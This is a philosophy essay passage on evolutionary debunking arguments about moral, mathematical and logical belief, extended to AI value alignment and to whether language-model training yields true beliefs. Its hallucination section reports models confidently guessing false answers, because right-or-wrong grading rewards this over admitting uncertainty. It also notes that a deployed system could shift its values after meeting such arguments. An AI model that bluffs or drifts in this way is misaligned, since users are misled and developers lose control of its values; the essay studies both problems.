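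In *The Real Conflict Between Science and Religion*, Philipse (2013) proposes a stricter rule, that we should accept a seriously disputed factual claim only if it comes from validated methods. He thinks claims about the supernatural fail this test. The rule explains why we believe astronomers and not astrologers. But the claim that there is no God of any kind is also factual and seriously disputed, and no validated method has produced it either. If we apply the rule evenly, we should hold no belief about whether there is a God.

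Philosophers disagree about whether God exists. Graham Oppy's essay *Naturalism* cites a 2009 survey of 3,226 respondents, most of them philosophers or graduate students in philosophy. In it, 72 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion called themselves theists, while 79 percent of the other philosophers called themselves atheists. Whether or not God exists, most people in one of these groups are wrong. Some of the difference probably arises because religious people are more likely to choose the subject, but that would mean years of study often leave people's views unchanged.

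Crisp uses disagreement of this sort to argue that an atheist who accepts evolution shouldn't trust her philosophical faculties. But a theist has to explain the disagreement too. If God wanted people to reason reliably about what ultimately exists, it is hard to see why so many careful people reach opposite conclusions. A theist can say that God meant us to know him through experience or revelation rather than abstract argument. She then has a reason to keep her faith that doesn't depend on philosophy, but she has no more reason than a naturalist does to trust her own metaphysical reasoning.

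## Do evolutionary origins undermine moral and mathematical beliefs?

Moral beliefs are also hard to check by observation, and evolution may have influenced them quite directly. Parents who cared about their children tended to leave more descendants than parents who didn't, and would have done so even if there were no truth about how we ought to treat children. Several philosophers have offered what are called debunking arguments about morality. They argue that the origin of our moral beliefs gives us a reason to stop holding them.

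Plantinga's argument is a global debunking argument, because it concerns all of a naturalist's beliefs. A local debunking argument relies on most of a person's beliefs to cast doubt on a few. For example, a man who learns from an optometrist that he is color-blind stops trusting his judgments of color, but he still trusts his hearing and his memory of what she told him. Similarly, someone who uses evolution to challenge moral beliefs can keep trusting biology, so she avoids the total self-defeat that threatens Plantinga's naturalist. But her reason for doubting moral beliefs must not apply equally well to biology.

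### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues against realism about value. She defines realism as the view that some truths about what is good, or what we have reason to do, do not depend on any of our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, approval and judgments about value. A realist thinks cruelty would be wrong even if everyone still approved of it after careful reflection. An antirealist thinks such truths depend in some way on our attitudes.

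In outline, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgments people make.
2. A realist must say either that this influence is unrelated to the independent truths about value or that it is related to them.
3. If it is unrelated, most of our evaluative judgments are probably mistaken, because only luck could have made them true.
4. If it is related, the realist has to say that our ancestors survived because they grasped these truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
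5. So realists cannot give a satisfactory account of how evolution is related to the truth about value.

In support of premise 1, Street lists judgments that people make in nearly every culture, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should help those who have helped us. People could have believed the opposite, but creatures with those beliefs would have left few descendants. In her view, selection acted on simpler tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its young, rather than on finished moral judgments, and these tendencies later influenced what people judged on reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's children.

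Street admits that this history is speculative and asks what would follow if it were roughly right. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the history, so a realist could also challenge premise 1.

To illustrate premise 3, Street imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat, which would then reach Bermuda only by chance. A realist could answer that people can steer by reflecting on their values, as they have for thousands of years. Street replies that we can assess a value only by comparing it with our other values, so if selection distorted nearly all of them, we are using distorted values to correct distorted values. Physics is different because the students who misjudged where a golf ball would fall could see where it landed, whereas nobody can see in the same way that an action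 was wrong.

The realist's other option is what Street calls the tracking account, on which we make these judgments because they are true and recognizing such truths helped our ancestors. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which the judgments were useful because they connected a situation with a helpful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Someone who thought she ought to repay help would repay it, and so would probably receive help again. This account is simpler, because it doesn't mention independent truths about value. It also explains more, such as why we believe we have special duties to our children. Parents who acted on this belief left more descendants, whereas the tracking account leaves it unclear why knowing that we have these duties would have been useful.

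Street concludes that we should give up realism and keep our moral beliefs. Clarke-Doane objects in *Debunking Arguments* that we don't usually respond to debunking by giving up realism. If we learn that the man who told us about a new species of bird is a pathological liar, we stop believing what he said about the bird rather than conclude that facts about birds depend on our attitudes. Street could answer that moral skepticism is much harder to accept than doubt about one bird, so we have more reason to reject whatever leads to it. That answer is reasonable for someone who is more certain that cruelty is wrong than that realism is true, but another person could accept the same premises and become a moral skeptic.

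### Joyce's argument

The philosopher Richard Joyce draws a skeptical conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). According to a lecture handout, *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), he starts with two kinds of helping. Selection favors helping a relative if

r × B > C,

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r measures how closely they are related. This is Hamilton's rule. Suppose an animal can give up one offspring of its own so that a relative has three more. For a full sibling, r is 1/2, and 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 is greater than 1, so selection favors helping. For a first cousin, r is 1/8, and 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 is less than 1, so it doesn't. Selection can also favor helping unrelated animals if they are likely to return the help.

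Joyce then asks what would make people help dependably. A desire to help might do so, but a tired or distracted person may have stronger desires. Someone who believes that she is required to help, whatever she happens to want, is less likely to give up. Joyce therefore thinks that we have an inborn tendency to believe in moral obligations. The handout reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. We evolved to make moral judgments because making them helped our ancestors reproduce.
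2. Making these judgments would have helped our ancestors reproduce even if the judgments were not true.
3. So we would have evolved to make them even if they were not true.
4. So we evolved to make them irrespective of their truth.
5. So our moral judgments are unjustified.

Premise 2 is essential because premise 1 is also true of judgments about tigers. Running from a tiger helps only if there is a tiger, but repaying a favor can bring further favors whether or not anyone is morally obliged to repay it.

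Joyce supports the last step with the example of John, who is neurotically paranoid about Sally and would think she was out to get him whatever she did. Once we know this, his suspicion gives us no reason to think she is. In another example, which Sinclair quotes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, a man learns that someone once slipped him a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Joyce thinks this discovery should undermine the man's confidence in his belief, though it doesn't show that Napoleon won. The example works best if we imagine that the pill is his only source, since a real person could still consult history books.

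Sinclair gives a counterexample to the simpler rule that a belief is unjustified if we can fully explain it without assuming that it is true. We are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise can't help explain why we believe this today. Our belief is justified because the regular motion of the Earth explains both the sunrises we have seen and the one we expect. A moral realist could look for a similar connection.

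### Third-factor replies

Philosophers call this kind of connection a third factor, because it links moral beliefs with moral truths even though neither explains the other. The philosopher David Enoch proposed one in 2010. He assumes that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Selection has pushed our values toward whatever promotes survival, so if survival is good, selection has also pushed them roughly toward the truth. Selection did not have to respond to goodness for this to happen.

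Erik Wielenberg, who also wrote about Plantinga's argument, uses rights as his example. He holds that any creature with certain mental abilities has moral rights. A creature needs those abilities to believe that it has rights, so any creature that holds this belief is correct. Evolution explains how we came to have the abilities, and the abilities explain both why we believe that we have rights and why the belief is true.

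These replies challenge premise 4 of Street's argument, because they let the realist relate selection to moral truth without the tracking account. They also cast doubt on Joyce's premise 2. If the features that make an action helpful to survival also make it right, it is no longer clear that our ancestors could have benefited from mostly false moral judgments.

The obvious objection is that Enoch and Wielenberg assume moral claims to defend moral beliefs. Selection would have led us to think that survival is good even if it weren't, so our confidence that it is good doesn't seem to help their defense. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, compares this reasoning to that of a man who tells his optometrist that he can't be color-blind because a chair is blue and looks blue to him.

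In *Debunking Morality*, Moon notes that Plantinga and his critics had already had a very similar dispute about which beliefs a naturalist may cite to stop a defeater from arising. Plantinga calls such a belief a defeater-deflector. For example, someone who learns that a 15-year-old girl is about to attempt an advanced calculus problem would normally expect her to fail, but not if they already knew that the girl was a mathematical genius taking courses at MIT. Moon suggests that Enoch should use the claim that survival is good as a defeater-deflector. Moral beliefs may be unlikely to be reliable given only realism and evolution, but fairly likely to be reliable once that claim is added.

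Someone who accuses Enoch of begging the question needs a rule, such as that a belief can protect our trust in a faculty only if it doesn't come from that faculty. Moon argues that this rule is false. Suppose a trustworthy scientist tells a woman that she is immune to XX, a drug that ruins most people's minds, and she then takes it. She has no reason to doubt her mind, because she knew she was immune before she took the drug. But all her beliefs come from her mind, so under the rule, her belief that she is immune could not protect her trust in it.

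Moon also describes a case that favors the critics. A man has been looking at a red wall and a white bowl when a reliable friend tells him that his dinner contained a drug that ruins most people's color vision. He can't defend his trust in his color vision by citing the colors he has seen. Moon suspects that the moral realist is more like this man but says he can't yet justify the suspicion.

The timing in the two cases gives some support to his suspicion. The woman learned of her immunity before she took XX, so the drug could not have produced that belief. The man ate the YY before he looked at the wall, so the drug might be why it looked red. A narrower rule would explain both results: we can't use a belief to dismiss worries about an influence that may have produced that belief. By this rule, Enoch can't cite the goodness of survival, because selection was shaping our ancestors' values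 long before anyone thought about whether survival was good. However, the man also has good reason to think that YY harms color vision. Enoch's critics still have to show that evolution similarly harms moral judgment.

### Is there good reason to think we are mistaken?

Vavova argues in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that the debunker can't show this. She distinguishes having no independent reason to think our moral beliefs are right from having good reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on any of the beliefs in question.

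The lack of an independent reason to trust our moral beliefs can't be enough reason to doubt them, because epistemic circularity leaves us without an independent reason to trust perception too. If this lack discredited our moral beliefs, it would also discredit our belief in evolution, which depends on perception. The debunker would then have a general skeptical argument, and Darwin's theory would add nothing to it.

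The debunker therefore needs evidence that evolution has led us into error. Vavova points out that this evidence depends on a premise about morality, namely that true moral beliefs sometimes differ from adaptive ones. Most of us accept this premise. For example, having as many children as possible might spread a man's genes, but we don't think he is morally required to do it. However, we know this only because we have views about what morality requires.

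Vavova argues that the debunker faces a dilemma. If we may use some of our moral beliefs, then we can identify where evolution has probably misled us and correct our mistakes. We might keep our belief that suffering is bad, for instance, and use it to question our indifference to strangers who suffer. If we may not use any moral beliefs, then for all we know morality does require whatever spreads our genes, so we have no evidence that evolution misled us. Vavova concludes that moral skepticism doesn't follow in either case, though she doesn't claim to have shown that our moral beliefs are true.

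A supporter of Street could answer that we can doubt that a drifting boat has reached Bermuda without knowing where Bermuda is, because the ocean is large and Bermuda is small. Similarly, there are countless consistent moral systems, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us the right one. But this reasoning assumes that each of these systems is about as likely to be true as any other, including systems in which agony is good for its own sake. Plantinga made a similar assumption when he treated strange contents for a belief as no less likely than ordinary ones. Vavova adds that there would be just as many possible systems if our values had come from somewhere else, so the argument again doesn't depend on evolution.

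Her dilemma is convincing against someone who wants to use evolution alone to discredit all moral beliefs. It reassures realists less, since they may still want to know why their beliefs match truths that have no effect on anything. Joyce has since argued in *Morality: From Error to Fiction* that moral intuitions are too untrustworthy to justify moral beliefs. Jaquet (2025) replies in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality* that Joyce's reasons for distrusting these intuitions don't withstand scrutiny.

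### One lion and another lion

Even if the usefulness of moral beliefs discredits them, Joyce thinks the same isn't true of arithmetic. He says we have "no grasp" of how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 could have helped anyone reproduce unless it was true. If his argument about morality also discredited this belief, he would regard the argument as refuted.

Clarke-Doane presents the case for Joyce's view with an example. Two people are hiding behind bushes, with one lion to the left and one to the right. Ann believes that 1 + 1 = 2, and Bob believes that 1 + 1 = 0. Bob is more likely to conclude that there are no lions, walk out and get eaten. It seems we can't explain why Ann's belief is better for her without saying that 1 and 1 really do make 2.

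Clarke-Doane replies that this confuses a fact about numbers with a fact about lions. Taken literally, "1 + 1 = 2" is about numbers, which most realists about mathematics think exist outside space and time and have no effects. Bob dies because of the lions. To explain his death, we need only say how many lions there are, which we can do without referring to numbers.

Let Lx mean that x is a lion on the left, and Rx that x is a lion on the right. In logic, ∃x means "there is something, x, such that", and ∀z means "everything, z, is such that". The situation is then:

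- There is exactly one lion on the left: ∃x(Lx and ∀z(if Lz, then z = x))
- There is exactly one lion on the right: ∃y(Ry and ∀z(if Rz, then z = y))
- No lion is on both sides: not ∃x(Lx and Rx)

The first line means that some lion is on the left and that any lion on the left is that same lion. It does not refer to the number 1. Call the lion on the left Leo and the one on the right Rex. They are different animals, since no lion is on both sides. Any lion on either side is Leo or Rex. It follows that:

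∃x∃y(x ≠ y, and each of x and y is a lion on one side or the other, and ∀z(if z is a lion on either side, then z = x or z = y))

This is what we ordinarily mean by saying that there are exactly two lions, and it follows logically from facts about where the lions are. If numbers didn't exist, "1 + 1 = 2" would be literally false, but Leo and Rex would still be waiting, and Ann would still do better than Bob. Her belief is useful because it leads her to expect two lions, and this expectation is correct whether or not numbers exist.

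Some philosophers object that a fact about lions doesn't explain why arithmetic is useful in general, since people also count berries, cliffs and enemies. Clarke-Doane considers replacing the fact about lions with a single logical principle about all properties, but he notes that many philosophers find our knowledge of such principles as puzzling as our knowledge of numbers. Another option is a template that we can fill in with lions, berries or anything else. This seems sufficient because selection acted on many particular occasions, and a logical truth about the objects involved can explain what happened on each one.

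### Do morality and mathematics stand or fall together?

In *Morality and Mathematics* (2012), Clarke-Doane concluded that the evolutionary challenge to moral realism applies equally to mathematical realism. If we can explain moral beliefs without moral truths, we can also explain arithmetical beliefs without truths about numbers. A debunker then has to doubt both kinds of belief or find some other difference between them.

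The philosophers of mathematics Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field had already asked, without mentioning evolution, how our beliefs about numbers could be reliable if numbers have no effects on us. Klenk (2017), in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, relates Street's argument to their challenge. The comparison suggests that the problem for realists is that moral and mathematical truths are isolated from everything that causes our beliefs, and evolution is only one of those causes.

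If the debunking succeeds, losing moral truth is more serious in practice than losing mathematical truth. If Ann stops believing in numbers, she can still use arithmetic to reach true conclusions about lions, so her practical life hardly changes. If she stops believing that anything is right or wrong, she may still know which actions help people cooperate, but she can't infer from this whether she ought to. This practical difference doesn't give anyone a better reason to believe that numbers exist.

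Another possible difference is how easily we could have held other beliefs. Clarke-Doane discusses two possible conditions on knowledge. A belief is sensitive if we wouldn't have held it had it been false, and safe if we couldn't easily have held a false belief instead. Most philosophers think that basic moral and mathematical truths, if there are any, could not have been false. On the usual view, this makes our beliefs in them automatically sensitive, because there is no possible situation in which they are false and we still believe them.

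If moral and mathematical truths could not have been different, then our beliefs about them are unsafe only if we could easily have had different beliefs. Clarke-Doane observes that debunkers sometimes suggest we could not. The more strongly selection pushed our ancestors toward valuing their children, the less easily they could have failed to value them. Street's imagined humans with the values of lions don't show that our values could easily have been different, since our ancestors were social primates and were not close to evolving into anything like lions. Still, many animal species have similar abilities with small numbers, while their ways of treating mates, rivals and young vary greatly. So we have more reason to think that evolution would have led us to the same arithmetic than to the same morality.

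Clarke-Doane also proposes a principle he calls Modal Security. It holds that if information undermines all our beliefs on a subject without directly showing that they are false, it does so by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. If this is right, the evolutionary argument fails against both morality and mathematics unless it gives us such a reason. He is not certain that the principle is true, and some cases count against it. For example, a law of nature might make everyone believe that a certain enormous number is prime. If the number is prime, it couldn't have failed to be, and nobody could have believed anything else, so the belief is both sensitive and safe. But someone who learned that the law had nothing to do with the number's factors would seem right to suspend judgment until she had done the calculation.

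### Logic

Logic raises a further difficulty for the debunker. We explained Ann's survival without numbers, but we needed logic to infer from the lions' positions that there were two of them. The debunker also uses logic to get from her premises to her conclusion. She can set aside her moral beliefs, and perhaps her belief in numbers, while she studies evolution, but she can't reason without some logic.

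Joyce distrusts moral beliefs because we can explain why people hold them without assuming that they are true. We can't do this for beliefs in logical truths, since every explanation implies every logical truth. Logical beliefs would therefore pass Joyce's test too easily, and Clarke-Doane argues that passing it isn't enough to show that they are reliable. Suppose a pill makes a man believe a long, complicated logical truth that he can't prove. The explanation of his belief implies that it is true, as any explanation would, but it would still be luck that he took this pill and not one for a similar falsehood.

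Clarke-Doane thinks debunkers overlook this because they confuse justifying our beliefs with explaining why they are reliable. If our best theory of why people believe in arithmetic implied that arithmetic is true, the evidence for the theory would help justify our belief in arithmetic, but it would not explain why our arithmetical beliefs tend to match the facts. The same is true of logic. A debunker who demands such an explanation for morality should admit that nobody has an uncontroversial one for logic. She could reply that we can't give up logic, whereas people can at least try to live without moral beliefs. That is a good practical reason to keep using logic, but it doesn't explain why our logical beliefs are reliable.

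### Giving AI systems human values

These arguments matter in practice to people who build AI systems. The alignment problem is how to make such systems act on appropriate values. It includes the technical problem of getting a system to act on the values its developers intend and the moral question of which values those should be. Dale and Saad (2024) point out in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that many technical proposals aim at human preferences. If evolution has distorted some of those preferences, a system that follows them will reproduce the distortion.

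A successful global argument would leave developers with no values they were justified in giving to a system. They couldn't avoid the problem by telling it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, because that decision would also rest on a moral judgment. Dale and Saad consider global arguments the least plausible kind, but they think an argument can matter without being sound. They imagine an engineer whose values are correct but who has misleading evidence that evolution has discredited them. They think it would be wrong to say that she should build those values into the system.

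Street offers antirealism as a way out. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, evolution can't have led our attitudes as a whole away from them. Dale and Saad reply that antirealism is itself a philosophical belief that evolution may have influenced. Particular values would also remain open to doubt. If moral truth is whatever people would accept with full information, then a value they would drop after learning its evolutionary origin is mistaken even on the antirealist's view. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Wei Dai (2025) compares home-made theories about the nature of morality to home-made cryptography, which experts expect to be insecure.

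Local arguments are easier to use. Jaquet argued in 2022 that our preference for our own species comes from a general tendency to favor our own group and is therefore unjustified. A developer who accepted this could correct that preference while keeping her other values, as Vavova suggests. According to Dale and Saad, this could affect whose interests an AI system considers, including those of animals and perhaps of AI systems.

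It is harder to decide how the system should respond when it encounters such arguments itself. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could keep these arguments from a capable system for long, since it could find them on the internet or work them out. A system that first encountered them after training might change its values after deployment. Training it to accept every debunking argument would be no better, because people can easily invent bad ones. Training it on a few good examples might also go wrong. A system that learned to discount the preference for our own species might also discount people's special concern for friends and family, since this too may come from favoring one's own group.

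Dale and Saad favor what they call a parliamentary approach. In the usual version, each moral view gets votes in proportion to our confidence in it. Suppose a developer is 80 percent confident that human interests count for more than the similar interests of animals, and Jaquet's argument lowers this to 50 percent. The view would lose some votes but still influence what the system does. This seems a sensible way to handle a local argument, but it would not help against a successful global one, because someone who trusted none of her moral beliefs would have no basis for dividing the votes.

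## Does training that rewards behavior or prediction make a learned system's beliefs true?

Plantinga's question about natural selection also arises for artificial intelligence. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. Its developers use a computer to gradually adjust billions of numbers in a neural network, called parameters, until the outputs score well, rather than writing the rules themselves. Because the score depends only on the outputs, it is unclear why the network's internal states should be true beliefs about the world, or beliefs at all.

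Some researchers have argued that such a model cannot track the truth. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called it a "stochastic parrot", a system that combines sequences of words from its training text without reference to their meaning. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". He accepted that it may contain knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does, in the figurative sense that Wikipedia "knows" Burundi is south of Rwanda.

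Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument confuses what a process rewards with how a system earns the reward. An investor may care only about profit, but to make a profit she needs accurate beliefs about the firms she invests in. Being able to tell truth from falsehood could likewise help a model predict words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) adds a comparison with evolution, in which natural selection favored genetic fitness rather than truth, yet people track the truth in some areas as a by-product.

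The reply rebuts the claim that truth-tracking is impossible, but it doesn't show that a model's beliefs are likely to be true. The comparison with evolution won't reassure anyone who accepts Plantinga's argument. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the question is largely empirical, since accuracy helps in some settings and not in others.

### Scoring a probability and rewarding a guess

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word of existing texts, and a prediction objective scores the probabilities it assigns. Afterwards, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions, people or automatic tests score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Like evolution, reinforcement learning is a form of behavioral selection because it changes the system according to what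 it does.

The usual prediction objective is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that a certain word comes next 70 percent of the time and another word comes next in the remaining cases. If the model gives the first word a probability q, its expected loss is:

L(q) = −0.7 × ln q − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

The table compares this loss with the expected reward from a simpler scheme, in which the reward is 1 if the model outputs the right word and 0 otherwise. Under that scheme, a model with any of these probabilities would output the first word.

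| Probability given to the first word | Expected log loss | Expected reward for the right guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.7 |

The loss L(q) is lowest when q equals the true probability. Its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only when q is 0.7, and the same calculation works for any other true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Rewarding right guesses, by contrast, gives an accurate model and an overconfident one the same score.

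Log loss therefore constrains a learned system in a way that natural selection never constrained animals. The two Pauls could assign very different probabilities and still run from the same tigers, because their desires made up for the difference. Log loss directly scores the probability a model reports, so no desire can make up for a wrong probability.

However, the score applies to the model's final output, and the states that lead to it might still have false contents. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a man who forecasts stock prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and reversing what he says. The forecasts are accurate even though they depend entirely on the uncle's false beliefs. Plantinga could suggest that a network also contains states with false contents that later steps reverse. But the uncle counts as having false beliefs because he uses them for something else,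 such as buying his own stocks. If a state inside a network does nothing except contribute to correct predictions, it is hard to see what would make its content false. A naturalist can give this reply if they accept the disputed claim, discussed earlier, that a state's use constrains its content.

### The target is text

A language model's probabilities can be accurate about text but inaccurate about the world. Suppose 80 percent of the texts that mention a goldfish's memory falsely say it lasts a few seconds, and the other 20 percent say it lasts much longer. A model that gives the false statement a probability of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.50. A model that gives it a probability of 0.1, which is closer to the truth about goldfish, has an expected loss of 1.86. Training would push the second model's probability toward 0.8.

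A model can predict better still by distinguishing writers. If the 20 percent are all biologists, and the earlier part of a text reveals who wrote it, the model can predict every text correctly. To do this, it needs to represent what biologists write about goldfish, which will usually match the facts because biologists are usually right about fish. But if all biologists made the same mistake, training the model to predict their texts would not correct it.

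For many subjects, the difference between predicting text and getting the facts right hardly matters. The training text can't contain every sum, so a model that has to complete "4,817 plus 2,965 is" will do best if it can add. Most writers also agree about which country a city is in because they know the answer. Training pushes a model only weakly toward truth when something other than the facts explains what people write, such as a popular story that everyone repeats.

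Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that even a text without a single error would lead a well-trained model to produce some falsehoods. There are exceptions, such as a model that always answers "I don't know" or one that only repeats its training text, but these predict new text badly. The proof compares producing true sentences with the easier task of telling true sentences from false ones. To use a model for the easier task, we count a sentence as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rates of error are then related as follows:

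error rate of the model's own text ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassified sentences) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid sentences, E is the number of plausible but false ones, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model cannot distinguish the one correct date from the 364 wrong ones, so it misclassifies half of a test set that is half true and half false. If it is perfectly calibrated, its error rate when it states a date is at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent, which is what we would expect from picking a date at random. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear only once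 indicates how many similar facts don't appear at all.

These errors differ from the one about goldfish. If a model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, its estimate isn't false, because equal probabilities are correct when no evidence favors any date. The error arises when the program picks one date and prints it. A model's false statements therefore don't show that it has false beliefs.

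### Right-or-wrong grading

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

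"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that test instructions specify how confident a model should be before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95 percent sure then gains 0.5 points on average by answering (0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5), while one that is 80 percent sure loses 1 point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1) and should abstain.

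Right-or-wrong grading harms a model's honesty more than its beliefs. To guess well, a system still has to pick the most likely answer, which it can do best by representing the facts accurately. But the grading doesn't reward it for representing how likely that answer is, or for reporting uncertainty. In a comparison that Kalai and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, so answers it gave a 70 percent probability were right about 70 percent of the time. Afterwards, its probabilities matched its accuracy less closely.

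### Does pretraining aim at truth?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant that a model's internal states may represent the world but argue that pretraining alone doesn't make any of them beliefs. Belief, unlike imagination, is correct only if it is true. A man who falsely believes that he is the head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken, even if the belief gives him confidence in the kitchen, but he makes no mistake if he only imagines it. In pretraining, the standard for a model's internal states is how much they help to predict text, so a false but simple picture of the world would meet that standard better than a true one if it predicted the text better.

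But similar reasoning seems to apply to people, since natural selection rewarded reproduction, not truth. A naturalist could extend Millikan's account of the beaver's tail slap to both people and language models. A state inside a language model might improve predictions only when a certain thing is true, and training might preserve it for that reason. Hofweber and colleagues would need to explain why selection for prediction rules out a standard of truth if selection for reproduction doesn't.

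They do think that a model can acquire beliefs in other ways. Developers might reward truthful answers, connect the model to a camera, or deliberately train it on text chosen for being true. Text that is true by accident would not be enough, because the question is what the internal states are for. They also object to the first method because raters can reward only what they believe. If the raters hold the popular view of goldfish, the training will reward the same mistake that pretraining did.

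Even if Hofweber and colleagues are right, a belief held to a standard of truth can still be false, as the chef's is.

### What competence requires

Behavioral selection looks more promising if the system has to succeed at many different tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about an agent that chooses actions to achieve a given goal. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, which has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. For every goal in a large class, each with up to n steps, the agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate.

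From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then work out how the environment behaves. If an action has a probability P of leading from one state to another, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most:

√(2 × P × (1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

Suppose P is one half and the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent. For goals of two steps, the limit on the error is about 0.75, so the estimate is useless. The limit falls to about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and about 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps.

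The observer gets this information by offering the agent a choice between incompatible goals. For example, a machine might pay out on 70 percent of pulls. The observer asks the agent to aim for either at most 20 payouts in 100 pulls or more than 20, and to show its choice by its first move. A competent agent chooses more than 20. As the observer raises the number from 20, the agent switches to the other goal at about 70, which reveals how often the machine pays out. An agent that was badly wrong about the machine would switch at the wrong point and so fail more often than it had to.

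The theorem depends on knowing the agent's goal. If we didn't know whether it wanted many payouts or few, we couldn't infer its expectations from its choices, because of the same trade-off between probability and utility. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant in which the agent acts consistently with its own picture of the environment but may not succeed. The same procedure then recovers that picture whether or not it is accurate, so only actual success shows that the agent's expectations are true.

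Richens and colleagues prove that this result does not extend to an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its first action. Such an agent could behave perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. This fits the earlier conclusion about animals with only a few fixed responses.

They also tested a version of their procedure on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions because they failed completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered the environment's behavior with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and to less general agents.

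An earlier theorem concerns changes in the environment rather than the goal. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps making good decisions after a sufficiently large set of such changes must have learned roughly what causes what. For example, someone who knows only that low barometer readings go with storms can predict the weather, but to keep predicting it well after a child tampers with the barometer, they must also know that the reading doesn't cause the storm. The theorem assumes that we know what counts as a good outcome for the agent, and that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment, just as a forecast doesn't affect the weather.

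These theorems support the naturalist's claim that success across many tasks requires accuracy, but they have limits that Plantinga could use. They show what a competent agent must have learned, but not how likely any kind of training is to produce one. The agent needn't learn about very rare events or anything that makes no difference to its tasks, so an agent that handled every practical problem might still be wrong about metaphysics. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have proved only that the information is present in the agent's choices, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Plantinga would call this information an indicator and ask why it should count as a belief.

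### Do models act on consistent beliefs?

One approach is to test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps us predict what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this in three domains in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The models had to judge whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each domain had 500 cases, with 16 prompts per case. The models had to give a probability or a rating for some prompts and make a decision for others, such as whether to order the test or accept a bet.

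Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model has a single degree of belief about each case and that all 16 responses depend on it. They estimated this degree of belief from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. They measured success by concordance, which is roughly how often the predictions put the actual responses in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weaker ones.

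Some of the prompts described the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, told to treat a missed case as twice as harmful as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gains two points or loses one. Anyone who maximizes expected value should respond identically to all three. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before they would bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest model shown. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive success that Smolin and Wilder got from the other responses together.

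It is less clear what has the belief. A model can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and that chain depends partly on chance. In a further experiment with two models, Smolin and Wilder generated several chains for the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which chain the model had written. The same network can therefore have somewhat different beliefs in different conversations.

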